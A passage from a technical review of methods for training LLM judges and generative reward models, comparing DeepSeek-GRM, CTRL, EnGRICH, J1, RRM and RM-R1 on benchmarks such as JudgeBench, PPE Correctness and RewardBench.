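| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with meta reward model | 68.1% | 70.0% | 56.9% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Scalar reward model | 68.8% | 73.2% | 56.8% | 68.8% | 66.0% |
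| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment with reference answer | 98.2% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 86.6% | 75.9% |

DeepSeek-GRM's verdicts on code were no better than chance, even with voting or filtering. The scalar model's remaining lead over the filtered votes comes entirely from code, as both average about 66% over the other four subjects. About two thirds of the filter's gain over plain voting came from IFEval, the instruction-following part. In mathematics, the filter added only 0.6 points.

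Using only the judgment with the highest meta score, instead of a vote among the top 16 of 32, raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 63.2% to 65.2% but lowered the four-benchmark average from 72.8% to 71.5%. This suggests that the gain on correctness comes more from the meta reward model scoring correct verdicts higher than from combining many critiques.

When DeepSeek-GRM was given the correct answer as a reference, a single judgment scored 91.6% on average. So it can compare an answer with a known solution, but often can't work out the solution itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models may pick up hidden features of questions and answers, while a model that writes critiques needs stronger reasoning to examine them thoroughly. J1-Llama-70B, a larger and stronger generative judge also trained with GRPO, scored 72.9% on PPE Correctness with the answers shown in one order.

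Liu and colleagues examined ten errors from each benchmark. The main causes were answers too complex for the model to judge, tasks such as counting and pattern matching, and a lack of expert knowledge. The principles were mostly sound, but their weights sometimes led to a wrong score. The researchers also disagreed with some benchmark labels.

In one published failure, it is hard to say whether DeepSeek-GRM or the label is wrong. A user complained that a list of live cryptocurrency prices was incorrect. In one answer, the assistant said it had no access to live data, while the other answer gave a new list of prices. The label favours the second answer. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first, even though its critique praised the accuracy of the second answer's prices, which it had no way to check. Those prices were probably invented, in which case the verdict is defensible, but the critique was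 wrong to praise their accuracy.

The paper's limitations section also says that generative reward models are much slower than scalar models of the same size, which makes them hard to use in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running eight judgments in parallel adds little delay but still uses about eight times the computation. The paper proposes giving the model tools such as a code interpreter, which might help most with the code pairs.

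### DeepSeek-R1 as a judge

Liu and colleagues also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 73.1% on JudgeBench, on 300 RewardBench items. It scored 84.9%, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 86.0% and a 236B model trained only with the first stage scored 85.3%. They conclude that long chains of thought don't significantly improve a general-purpose reward model. But with 300 items, the standard error is about 2 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

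For hard pairs, the section scores matter more than the average. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.3% on Safety, compared with 88.0% for a single judgment from DeepSeek-GRM, but its 95.6% on Reasoning was the highest in the experiment. DeepSeek-GRM scored 91.0% on Reasoning even with 32 votes and the meta reward model. Despite DeepSeek-R1's disappointing average, the experiment therefore supports using long reasoning to judge correctness, although this takes far more tokens.

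### What a reward for the verdict teaches

A correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound critique because a judge choosing between two responses can often be right by guessing. Suppose a judge finds the real error in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. By the same calculation, a judge with 59.8% accuracy, like DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness, would find the error in about 20% of pairs, and two thirds of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. These shares are only illustrative because real judges don't simply guess when they miss an error. Sound critiques still receive more reward on average, so the judge can learn from the reward, but the signal gets noisier as the pairs get harder.

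Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured this mismatch on HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which people chose the better answer and explained why. They counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments did not sufficiently match the human ones. By this measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1, a judge trained to reason. Models solving mathematics problems very rarely gave a right answer with invalid reasoning, because a guess among many possible answers seldom succeeds.

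Some of these critiques may be valid but give different reasons from the human's. But it is harder to check a critique without a human one for comparison. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 73% accurate at classifying critiques as correct or incorrect when asked directly, and 92% accurate when it compared their main arguments with those of a human critique.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between two OpenAI models. o3 and o3-mini chose the better HelpSteer3 answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human reasons only about half as well. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the same answer. o3 checked the length, while o3-mini praised an answer for having the heading "Under 100 Characters".

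Agreeing with human reasons is a different skill from finding errors. o3-mini does badly on this measure of agreement but reached 80.9% on JudgeBench at high effort, so a low score here doesn't rule out doing well on hard pairs. HelpSteer3 mostly tests preferences, where several reasons can be relevant, whereas a critique of a hard pair has to identify the step or fact that makes one answer wrong.

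### Rewarding critiques that lead to better code

CTRL trains code critics by rewarding critiques for their usefulness. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the critic from the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model. The critic reads a problem and one program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

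In the first stage, the researchers run each program on tests and give the critic the results as a hint for writing its critique. They then train the critic to produce such critiques without the hint. In the second stage, which uses GRPO, the critic writes eight critiques of a program, and a separate generator revises the program once for each critique. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes all tests and 0 otherwise, so correctly guessing that a program is wrong earns little unless the critique also helps the generator fix it.

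Results on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, show that the usefulness of critiques and the accuracy of verdicts can improve separately. The verdict score is F1 averaged over passing and failing programs.

| Critic | Problems solved after one revision | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 61.2 |
| First stage only | 8.36% | 68.6 |
| Both stages | 11.76% | 69.1 |

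The first stage made the verdicts much more accurate, but the critiques were no more useful overall because they too often led the generator to break correct programs. Reinforcement learning made the critiques more useful and barely changed the verdicts. Five rounds of revision with the finished critic raised the share of problems the generator solved from 7.88% to 16.24%.

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on hard pairs from JudgeBench. It scored 64.3%, even though it was trained only on code and its base model was weaker than GPT-4o, which wrote the answers. The critic judged each answer separately several times, and the answer with more "correct" verdicts won. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best scalar reward model also scored 64.3% in the original JudgeBench tests. The scalar model is the fairer comparison because it also scores each answer separately.

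### Learning from human critiques

Few subjects have tests that can show whether a critique helped. EnGRICH, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *EnGRICH*, instead learns from human critiques. These are expensive, so only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs have one, and the rest have only a label for the better answer. From the human critiques, a helper model learns to list up to five key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

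q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with three matched points, one missing point and one incorrect point has a score q of 6/9, or 0.67. A judgment with a correct verdict receives a reward of 1 + 0.5q, in this case 1.33, while one with a wrong verdict receives 0 regardless of its critique. GRPO can therefore still learn from differences between the critiques when all the sampled verdicts are correct. When all are wrong, the judge revises one judgment after seeing its missed and incorrect points, but without seeing the correct verdict. If the new verdict is right, the revised judgment replaces the old one in the group.

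For a judge based on Gemma 3 12B, removing the critique score from the reward raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. The full method averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for GRPO with a reward for the verdict alone. Li and colleagues didn't test on JudgeBench or PPE Correctness. Several of their seven benchmarks include some mathematics or code, but they report only one accuracy score per benchmark, so the gain on hard correctness pairs is unknown. They also acknowledge that q depends on the helper models' key points and labels, and that a revision with the right verdict may not contain better evidence.

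Human critiques may not be necessary. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) check whether a judge's explanation is valid and supports its verdict. They then train the judge to prefer the stronger of two explanations for the same correct verdict. This raised position-consistent accuracy by up to 14.8 points.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* provides more direct evidence on hard pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a judge by multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched human ones, so it needed both to earn a high reward. The judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 7 points (about 25 of the 350 pairs) more than one trained on verdicts alone. The human reasons came from HelpSteer3 and explained ordinary preferences, but training on them also helped the judge choose between GPT-4o's correct and incorrect answers.

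## J1: training a judge to think by rewarding correct verdicts

J1 is a family of judges from Meta, trained to reason by rewarding only correct verdicts. Whitehouse and colleagues trained them from open Llama and Qwen models with GRPO. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 48.6% to 60.0% for the 70B Llama model and from 32.3% to 42.0% for the 8B one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) later used judges trained with this kind of reward to train other models.

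### Pairs with a known better answer

To reward correct verdicts, the trainer has to know which answer in each pair is better. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no official answer, so Whitehouse and colleagues used pairs in which one answer is worse by design. They had about 22,000 pairs, and attribute 17,000 to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 to the mathematics problems in MATH.

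For a WildChat question, a language model writes a closely related question with a different meaning, then answers the new question well. That answer is used as the worse answer to the original question. In one training pair, the original question is whether three objects can stand in a line with the table to the right of the bag, the table to the left of the box, and the bag to the right of the box. They can't, because the first two conditions put the bag to the left of the box, contradicting the third. In the altered puzzle, the bag is to the left of the box and the box is to the left of the table, which is possible. The reasoning in the worse answer is correct for the altered puzzle, but its conclusion, "possible", is wrong for the original.

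For MATH, a model attempts each problem several times, and J1 pairs a solution that reaches the official answer with one that doesn't. Only these pairs closely resemble the hard pairs in JudgeBench, because their errors are ones a model made while trying to solve the problem. A judge can often choose the better response in a WildChat pair by rereading the question.

The method comes from EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 17,588 WildChat pairs and 4,141 MATH pairs, so less than a fifth of the data came from mathematics.

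### Rewarding verdicts in both orders

Each pair appears in both orders within the same training batch, and the judge writes five judgments per prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge is right in both orders.

Suppose one judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, while another is right 60% of the time in either order. Both earn an average of 0.6 from the ordinary reward. But if the judgments are independent, the first judge is right in both orders 27% of the time and the second 36%, so the second earns more from the consistency reward.

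The table shows how the 8B judge did with different training.

| Training | JudgeBench, one order | JudgeBench, other order | JudgeBench, both | PPE Correctness, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 42.3% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| One random order per pair | 48.3% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 38.3% |
| Both orders | 63.1% | 51.4% | 42.0% | 39.1% |
| Consistency reward | 52.3% | 64.6% | 45.4% | 43.9% |

The headline score of 42.0% comes from training on both orders without the consistency reward. Adding that reward would have raised the score to 45.4%. Most of the headline judge's improvement is in consistency. Its both-order score rose by 9.7 points, while its accuracy averaged over the two orders rose by only 2.4 points, from 54.9% to 57.3%. A developer who shows the judge each pair once, in random order, would see only the 2.4-point gain.

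Small differences on JudgeBench may also be due to chance. In another run, Whitehouse and colleagues gave incorrect verdicts a negative reward instead of 0. Under GRPO this should hardly affect what the judge learns, yet the JudgeBench score rose 2.9 points, from 42.0% to 44.9%. The consistency reward's gain on JudgeBench was similar, at 3.4 points. Its 4.8-point gain on PPE Correctness is stronger evidence that it helps, because that set has 12,700 pairs.

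Neither reward helps with a judge that always picks the first answer. Its verdicts all earn 1 when the better answer comes first and 0 when it comes second, and its consistency reward is always 0. The judge learns nothing because the rewards within each prompt are equal.

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a second advantage, calculated over the judgments from both orders together. For the judge that always picks the first answer, the rewards then have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so correct judgments get an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. This method raised a 7B judge's score on JudgeBench from 49.1% to 56.9%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 52.0% with one order per pair and 51.7% with both orders as separate prompts. The joint advantage alone left the score at 49.1%, so the judge evidently needs the comparison within each order as well.

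Later work also suggests that training needs to address response order specifically. In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning improved the order-consistency score by 1.4 points, while consistency-aware training improved it by 5.3. *MJ1* (2026) applies J1's consistency reward to judges of images and text, and pools the two orders when calculating advantages. Without such measures, the effect of order can be large. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order shifted the accuracy of RRM-7B, another judge trained with reinforcement learning, by 46.2 points on PPE's instruction-following pairs.

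### J1, EvalPlanner and models distilled from R1

Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with two other ways of training Llama models to reason. In the table, a judge gets credit for a comparison only if its verdict is correct in both orders.

| Judge on JudgeBench | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5% | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner | 30.2% | 56.6% |
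| J1 | 42.0% | 60.0% |

DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Llama to imitate 800,000 outputs, mostly long reasoning, from its much larger model R1. These models learned to solve problems at length but weren't specifically trained as judges. On JudgeBench they got 6 and 9 fewer pairs right than the untrained models. These losses are too small to show that distillation did harm, but long reasoning alone clearly didn't help there. It did help on RM-Bench, where the same two models gained 15.3 and 11.3 points. Some of the distilled models' judgments may have been cut off before reaching a verdict, if the 4,096-token output limit that Whitehouse and colleagues set applied to them too.

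R1 itself scored 68.9%, well ahead of J1-Llama-70B, but its score depends on the set-up. Tan and colleagues had measured 73.1%, and Xu and colleagues got 74.9% with a different prompt. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by 21 pairs, more than many of the training methods gained.

EvalPlanner writes an evaluation plan after reading only the question, then applies the plan to both answers and gives a verdict. For each training pair, Saha and colleagues sampled five plans and carried out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. They fine-tuned the judge on judgments with correct verdicts, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred judgment was the one with the correct verdict.

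EvalPlanner and J1 learn from the same kind of answer pairs and use the same test of success. The main difference is that EvalPlanner's DPO uses judgments collected before each round of training, whereas J1's GRPO keeps sampling new ones as the judge changes. EvalPlanner's results suggest that training on newer judgments works better. On RewardBench, one round of DPO gave 92.3% with 5,000 pairs and 92.5% with all 22,000. Splitting the 22,000 pairs over two rounds, with new judgments from the improved model in the second, gave 93.9%.

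On JudgeBench, J1 leads EvalPlanner by only 12 pairs at 70B but by 41 at 8B, where EvalPlanner did no better than the untrained model. EvalPlanner's success also depended on the version of Llama. It gained 8 points when trained from Llama-3.3-70B, but went only from 50.3% to 50.9% when trained from Llama-3.1-70B, getting 13 more reasoning pairs right but 9 fewer knowledge pairs.

Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast with a 7B judge. Their starting judge scored 49.1% on JudgeBench. Training it to imitate judgments from Llama-3.1-70B lowered the score to 42.9%, and DPO on that model's judgments lowered it to 46.6%, while every version of ordinary GRPO raised it. They suggest that another model's judgments differ too much from what the judge would write itself, and that the teacher's ability limits what the judge can learn.

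J1 training raises JudgeBench accuracy much less when the starting model already reasons well. Qwen3-32B, which writes a long chain of thought even without training as a judge, scored 70.8% before J1 training and 71.4% after it, or two more pairs judged correctly.

### Large gains in mathematics, smaller ones in science

PPE Correctness gives a clearer view of individual subjects because it has many more pairs. The scores below use a single random order.

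| Judge | Overall | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus (code) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 54.7% | 56.3% | 62.9% | 51.4% | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 52.8% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 50.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| J1-Llama-8B | 59.2% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 54.0% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.7% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 70.2% | 78.4% | 81.7% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
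| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 67.3% |

J1 training removed almost half of the 70B model's errors in mathematics but only about an eighth on GPQA, the science questions. At 8B, the GPQA score rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, still close to guessing. One likely reason is that the training data included mathematics pairs with natural errors but nothing comparable for science. Another is that a reward for correct verdicts can teach a judge to use its knowledge better but probably adds little knowledge. The results in the table aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

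Code is also difficult. J1-Llama-70B beats DeepSeek's scalar reward model overall but trails it by 2.8 points on code.

J1 training improved Qwen3-32B far more on PPE Correctness than on JudgeBench. Training it on both pairwise and pointwise judging raised its overall score from 66.5% to 76.8% and its GPQA score from 53.6% to 68.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues report this version as their best on PPE Correctness. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the token limit, because a judgment cut off before its verdict can't be counted as correct.

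### Scoring answers separately and voting

The pointwise version of J1 scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. Training requires no human scores. The judge scores the two answers in a pair separately and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

On PPE Correctness, the pointwise 70B judge scored the right answer higher in 65.0% of pairs and tied in 13.7%. The pairwise judge chose the right answer in both orders in 61.2% of pairs, so the pointwise judge looks better if ties and verdicts that change with the order count as errors. But if a coin flip decided the ties, the pointwise judge would be right about 71.9% of the time, slightly below the pairwise judge's 72.9% in a single order. Overall, the two are about equally accurate.

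Training one model on both tasks worked better than training two separate models. The combined Qwen judge reached 76.8% on pairs in a single order and 70.6% when scoring answers separately, compared with 74.6% and 69.3% for the single-task Qwen models.

Sampling more judgments helped the pairwise judge very little. A majority vote over 32 judgments raised J1-Llama-70B's overall score from 72.9% to 73.7% and its score on GPQA by 0.6 points, but generating the judgments took about 32 times as much computation. Voting corrects mistakes that vary between samples, so the judge presumably makes most of its remaining errors repeatedly.

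For the pointwise judge, averaging 32 scores per answer raised accuracy from 65.0% to 74.8%. A coin flip on each tie would already bring it to about 71.9%, so much of this gain probably comes from separating tied answers. (The published scores for the five subjects average 77.8%, not 74.8%. The code score of 81.9% is the likely error, since it would have to be about 67% for the average to be right.)

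### What the judges write

J1's judgments are fairly short. During training, most pairwise versions of the 8B judge settled at around 500 tokens, and the pointwise version settled at 300 to 400 because it doesn't have to compare two responses. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varying its word choices more. With the bonus, the judgments grew longer but more repetitive, and the 8B judge's JudgeBench score fell from 42.0% to 39.4%.

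In one of two experiments comparing judges with and without written reasoning, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a scalar reward model from the same 8B Llama and on the same pairs as J1. The scalar model scored 57.5% on PPE, including the human-preference part, and J1 scored 59.8%. The comparison also covers JudgeBench, but its column headings appear to be mixed up, since the 73.4% listed under JudgeBench for J1 is its RM-Bench score elsewhere in the paper. If the JudgeBench and RM-Bench headings were swapped, the JudgeBench scores are 51.1% for the scalar model and 58.5% for J1, presumably under a more lenient scoring rule than the one that gave J1 42.0%.

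In the other experiment, Saha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B to output only a verdict. This raised its RewardBench score from 84.0% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning it to write a plan and its execution first gave 86.8%, and adding DPO gave 90.5%. Writing out the reasoning helped little until DPO improved it. But the experiment didn't include DPO without reasoning, so the last gain can't be credited to the reasoning alone.

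In its published judgments, J1 sets out criteria, works out a reference answer, checks both answers against it and sometimes corrects an earlier step. In one example, the problem is to find the total of the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so J1 calculates the total as 5 × 21 = 105. It then confirms answer A, which lists all 15 subsets and gets 105, and finds an addition mistake in answer B.

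The prompt printed in the paper already calls for criteria, a detailed comparison and, when helpful, a reference answer, so training alone did not produce all these habits. The prompt has no instruction for the judge to recheck its own work. The examples show what J1 can do, but not how often it does so or whether these steps cause the higher accuracy.

A second example shows J1 reaching the right verdict with a partly mistaken explanation. The task is to find the area of an isosceles right triangle from the two endpoints of its hypotenuse. The hypotenuse is √52 and each leg is √26, so the area is ½ × √26 × √26 = 13. Answer B instead multiplies half the hypotenuse by a leg and then incorrectly simplifies the result to 26. J1 identifies both mistakes but calls the simplification the "key error". Correcting it would give about 18.4, which is still wrong because the more basic mistake is using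 a leg as the height above the hypotenuse.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rewarding the final verdict the dominant way to train judges and notes that it gives every token in a judgment the same credit. In the triangle example, training would equally reinforce the correct calculation of the area and the sentence that misidentifies the main error.

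## RRM and RM-R1: long reasoning against direct verdicts

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests what written reasoning adds to a judge by training the same model twice on the same pairs, once to think before its verdict and once to give the verdict immediately. Thinking removed most of a 32B judge's errors on mathematics and code pairs but made it worse on trick questions in chat, and its overall RewardBench score rose by less than a point. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a judge that treats reasoning questions and chat questions differently.

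### RRM and its training pairs

RRM takes a question and exactly two answers, reasons at length, and picks the better answer, with no option to declare a tie. The researchers started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so RRM could solve problems step by step before it learned to judge.

The training set has about 420,000 pairs. Two public collections, Skywork-Reward and Tülu 3, supplied 80,000 each. For another 80,000, a 1.5B model answered each question twice and GPT-4o picked the better answer. The remaining 180,000 each contain a correct and an incorrect answer to a question that a program can check. These are the most like hard pairs, though models of only 1.5B and 7B wrote the answers. They made up only one in eight of the 32B judge's training examples, while five in eight came from Skywork-Reward. The 7B judge's training included none of them.

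Training used GRPO with 16 judgments per pair and a reward of +1 for choosing the better answer and −1 otherwise. As with J1, the reward does not depend on the reasoning.

### The same judge without the thinking

The control, DirectJudge, uses the same base models, training data and inputs as RRM but outputs its verdict without reasoning. The table shows their scores on the four sections of RewardBench.

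| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| RRM-7B | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| RRM-32B | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM-32B, 16 votes | 96.1% | 81.4% | 91.6% | 98.6% | 91.9% |

In the Reasoning section, thinking halved the 7B judge's error rate and cut the 32B judge's from 9.1% to 1.7%. The 32B judge lost 4 points on Chat Hard, or about 18 of 456 pairs. Sixteen votes recovered almost none of that loss, so RRM evidently makes most of these mistakes repeatedly. The 7B judge lost almost 5 points on Safety.

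The two judges use the same data and base models, so neither can explain the gain in the Reasoning section. But their training methods may differ. If DirectJudge was trained by ordinary fine-tuning, the usual method for one-word verdicts, part of the gap could come from the other judge's reinforcement learning. The base models may also put DirectJudge at a disadvantage, since DeepSeek trained them to reason before answering. A judge built from an ordinary chat model might lose less by answering immediately.

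RewardBench also limits the comparison, because its mathematics pairs set a reference solution against a model's incorrect one, so a judge can pick the correct solution by its style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve scores on newer tests. The only other published test of DirectJudge measures agreement with human preferences, where RRM led by 2 to 3 points. DirectJudge has no score on PPE Correctness or JudgeBench, where a comparison with RRM would be more informative about hard pairs.

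### Mathematics and science pairs from PPE

RRM's own scores on three PPE Correctness subjects, with the answers in one random order, show large differences between subjects.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 66.5% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| RRM-7B, five votes | 68.3% | 90.5% | 58.3% |
| RRM-32B | 80.5% | 94.3% | 67.4% |
| RRM-32B, five votes | 81.3% | 95.4% | 68.4% |

The 7B judge got 88% of the mathematics pairs right without training on any of the 180,000 checkable pairs, which suggests that much of its skill came from the base model's ability to solve problems. On GPQA's science questions, it was only 8 points better than guessing. The 32B judge scored 14 points higher than the 7B judge on MMLU-Pro and 9.5 points higher on GPQA, but only 6.3 points higher on MATH. Larger models store more facts, so this pattern fits the idea that thinking helps most where the judge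 can derive the answer.

On the three PPE subjects reported for both models, RRM-32B averaged 80.7% and J1-Llama-70B averaged 77.0%. RRM-32B led by 8.3 points on MATH but by only 1.5 on each of the other two subjects. J1-Llama-70B's overall score of 72.9% also includes PPE's code and instruction-following pairs, which RRM-32B's average leaves out.

Five votes raised RRM-32B's average by one point, to 81.7%, for five times the computation.

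### Picking one answer from many

RRM compares only two answers at a time, so choosing among more takes a tournament. In a knockout, RRM compares the answers in random pairs, and the winners advance to the next round. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so n answers need n − 1 comparisons. In a round robin, RRM compares every pair of answers, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

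For 16 answers, a knockout takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons and a round robin takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120. The round robin can run all its comparisons at once, while the knockout needs four rounds in sequence. A knockout also eliminates an answer after one loss, whereas in a round robin the correct answer could lose one of its 15 comparisons and still come first. If only one of the 16 answers is correct and the judge is right in 94.3% of comparisons (RRM-32B's accuracy on MATH pairs), with independent errors, the correct answer wins the knockout with probability 0.943⁴, or 79%.

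The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight answers to each MATH question and used RRM to choose one. A wrong verdict matters less when many of the eight answers are correct. The table gives the share of questions where RRM chose a correct answer, and the number of judgments needed if the round robin compares each pair once.

| Method | Judgments per question | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
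| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes per comparison | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight votes per comparison | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Taking the most common of the eight final answers, without a judge, gave 86.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 91.7%. RRM-32B closed about two thirds of that gap with seven judgments. Using 224 judgments, the most of any method, added only another half a percentage point.

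Voting helped more when RRM chose among 32 answers to each GPQA science question in PPE, using a five-round knockout, than when it judged single pairs. RRM-32B chose a correct answer to 61.1% of the questions with one judgment per comparison and 64.3% with five votes. On single GPQA pairs, five votes had added only one point. Small improvements in each comparison can add up because a correct answer may have to win several rounds.

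### Longer thinking

The RRM team also varied how long the judge could reason. They stopped the reasoning at a token limit and left 100 tokens for the verdict, because RRM-32B's output after reasoning was always shorter than that. On RewardBench, the 7B, 14B and 32B judges all became more accurate as the limit rose.

Stopping a judge mid-calculation may hurt its accuracy more than training it to be brief would. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate 14B judge for each token limit, from 512 to 8,192. Average accuracy over three benchmarks still rose with the limit. That average includes chat and safety pairs, so we can't tell from it how many tokens a hard pair needs.

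Training also changed what the judge writes. Words such as "wait" and "verify" appeared in 63% of RRM-32B's judgments, compared with 53% for its base model, and phrases for breaking a problem down fell from 17% to 8%. These word counts are weak evidence of better checking. The word list for "comparison", for example, includes "more", which could appear in almost any judgment. In one published example, RRM-32B first treats an ambiguous expression as probably a power, then switches interpretation several times and ends with multiplication.

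### RM-R1: solve the problem or write criteria

RM-R1's prompt tells the judge to classify each question before evaluating the answers. If the question needs mathematics, code, specialist knowledge or several steps of deduction, the judge solves it and compares both answers with its own solution. For other questions, including safety questions and ordinary conversation, it writes weighted criteria, explains why it chose them, and applies them to the two answers.

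Chen and colleagues trained two groups of RM-R1 models. One group started from ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models, which first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted these judgments, and OpenAI's o3 corrected the roughly one quarter that reached the wrong verdict, using the draft and the correct verdict. The researchers then trained this group with GRPO on 64,000 pairs, with seven judgments per pair and the same +1 or −1 reward as RRM. The other group started from the same R1-distilled Qwen models as RRM and went straight to GRPO. The published prompt for this second group is shorter and has no classification step, so its results provide little evidence on whether it helps to treat the two kinds of question differently.

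Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in Skywork-Reward. In one group of pairs, about 30% of the collection, every rejected answer contained a chat-formatting marker and no accepted answer did. A judge could learn to look for the marker and ignore the content. They dropped these pairs, most of which were in mathematics and code. The description of RRM's training data mentions no such filter, although RRM drew more heavily on Skywork-Reward than on any other source.

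### Which parts of the training helped

Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to the 32B chat model and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.5% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| With written criteria | 82.5% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| With criteria and classification | 82.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
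| Full RM-R1, with imitation first | 83.1% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

RM-R1 concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but that step produced about two thirds of the overall gain and 8.1 of the 8.9 points gained in the Reasoning section. Adding criteria alone did not help in that section, but also having the judge classify each question and solve the reasoning ones itself added 2.1 points. The paper also says imitation improved every category, but the Reasoning score fell by 1.1 points when that stage was added.

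Imitation did make training more stable. Without it, the 14B judge's reasoning grew steadily longer and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. When imitation was included, the reasoning became shorter at first and then longer again, while the reward kept rising.

A second experiment compares judges trained to reason with judges trained to output only the verdict.

| Training of the 32B chat model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
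|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Written judgments, same 9,000 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Full RM-R1, all pairs | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

With all the data, RM-R1 beat the judge trained only on verdicts by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. But RM-R1 also had reinforcement learning, while the other judge had only fine-tuning. In the 9,000-pair comparison, where both judges learned by fine-tuning alone, reasoning gained only 1.5 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on RewardBench. The reasoning judge still had extra information, because it learned from explanations by Claude and o3 while the other judge saw only labels.

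*GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down results by subject for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained to judge with and without reasoning. On JudgeBench, the reasoning version scored 83.7% in the reasoning category, compared with 69.4% for the direct one, but gained only 2.1 points in coding and almost nothing in knowledge or mathematics. On RM-Bench, it gained more than 8 points in both mathematics and code. The reasoning version also trained on 1.5 million additional pairs that it had labelled itself, so the gains can't all be attributed to reasoning. The direct judge scored 90.8% on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, which is surprisingly high for an 8B model given that o3-mini at high effort scored 67.5%. Overlap with the training data may explain this.

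### Correct verdicts with weaker reasons

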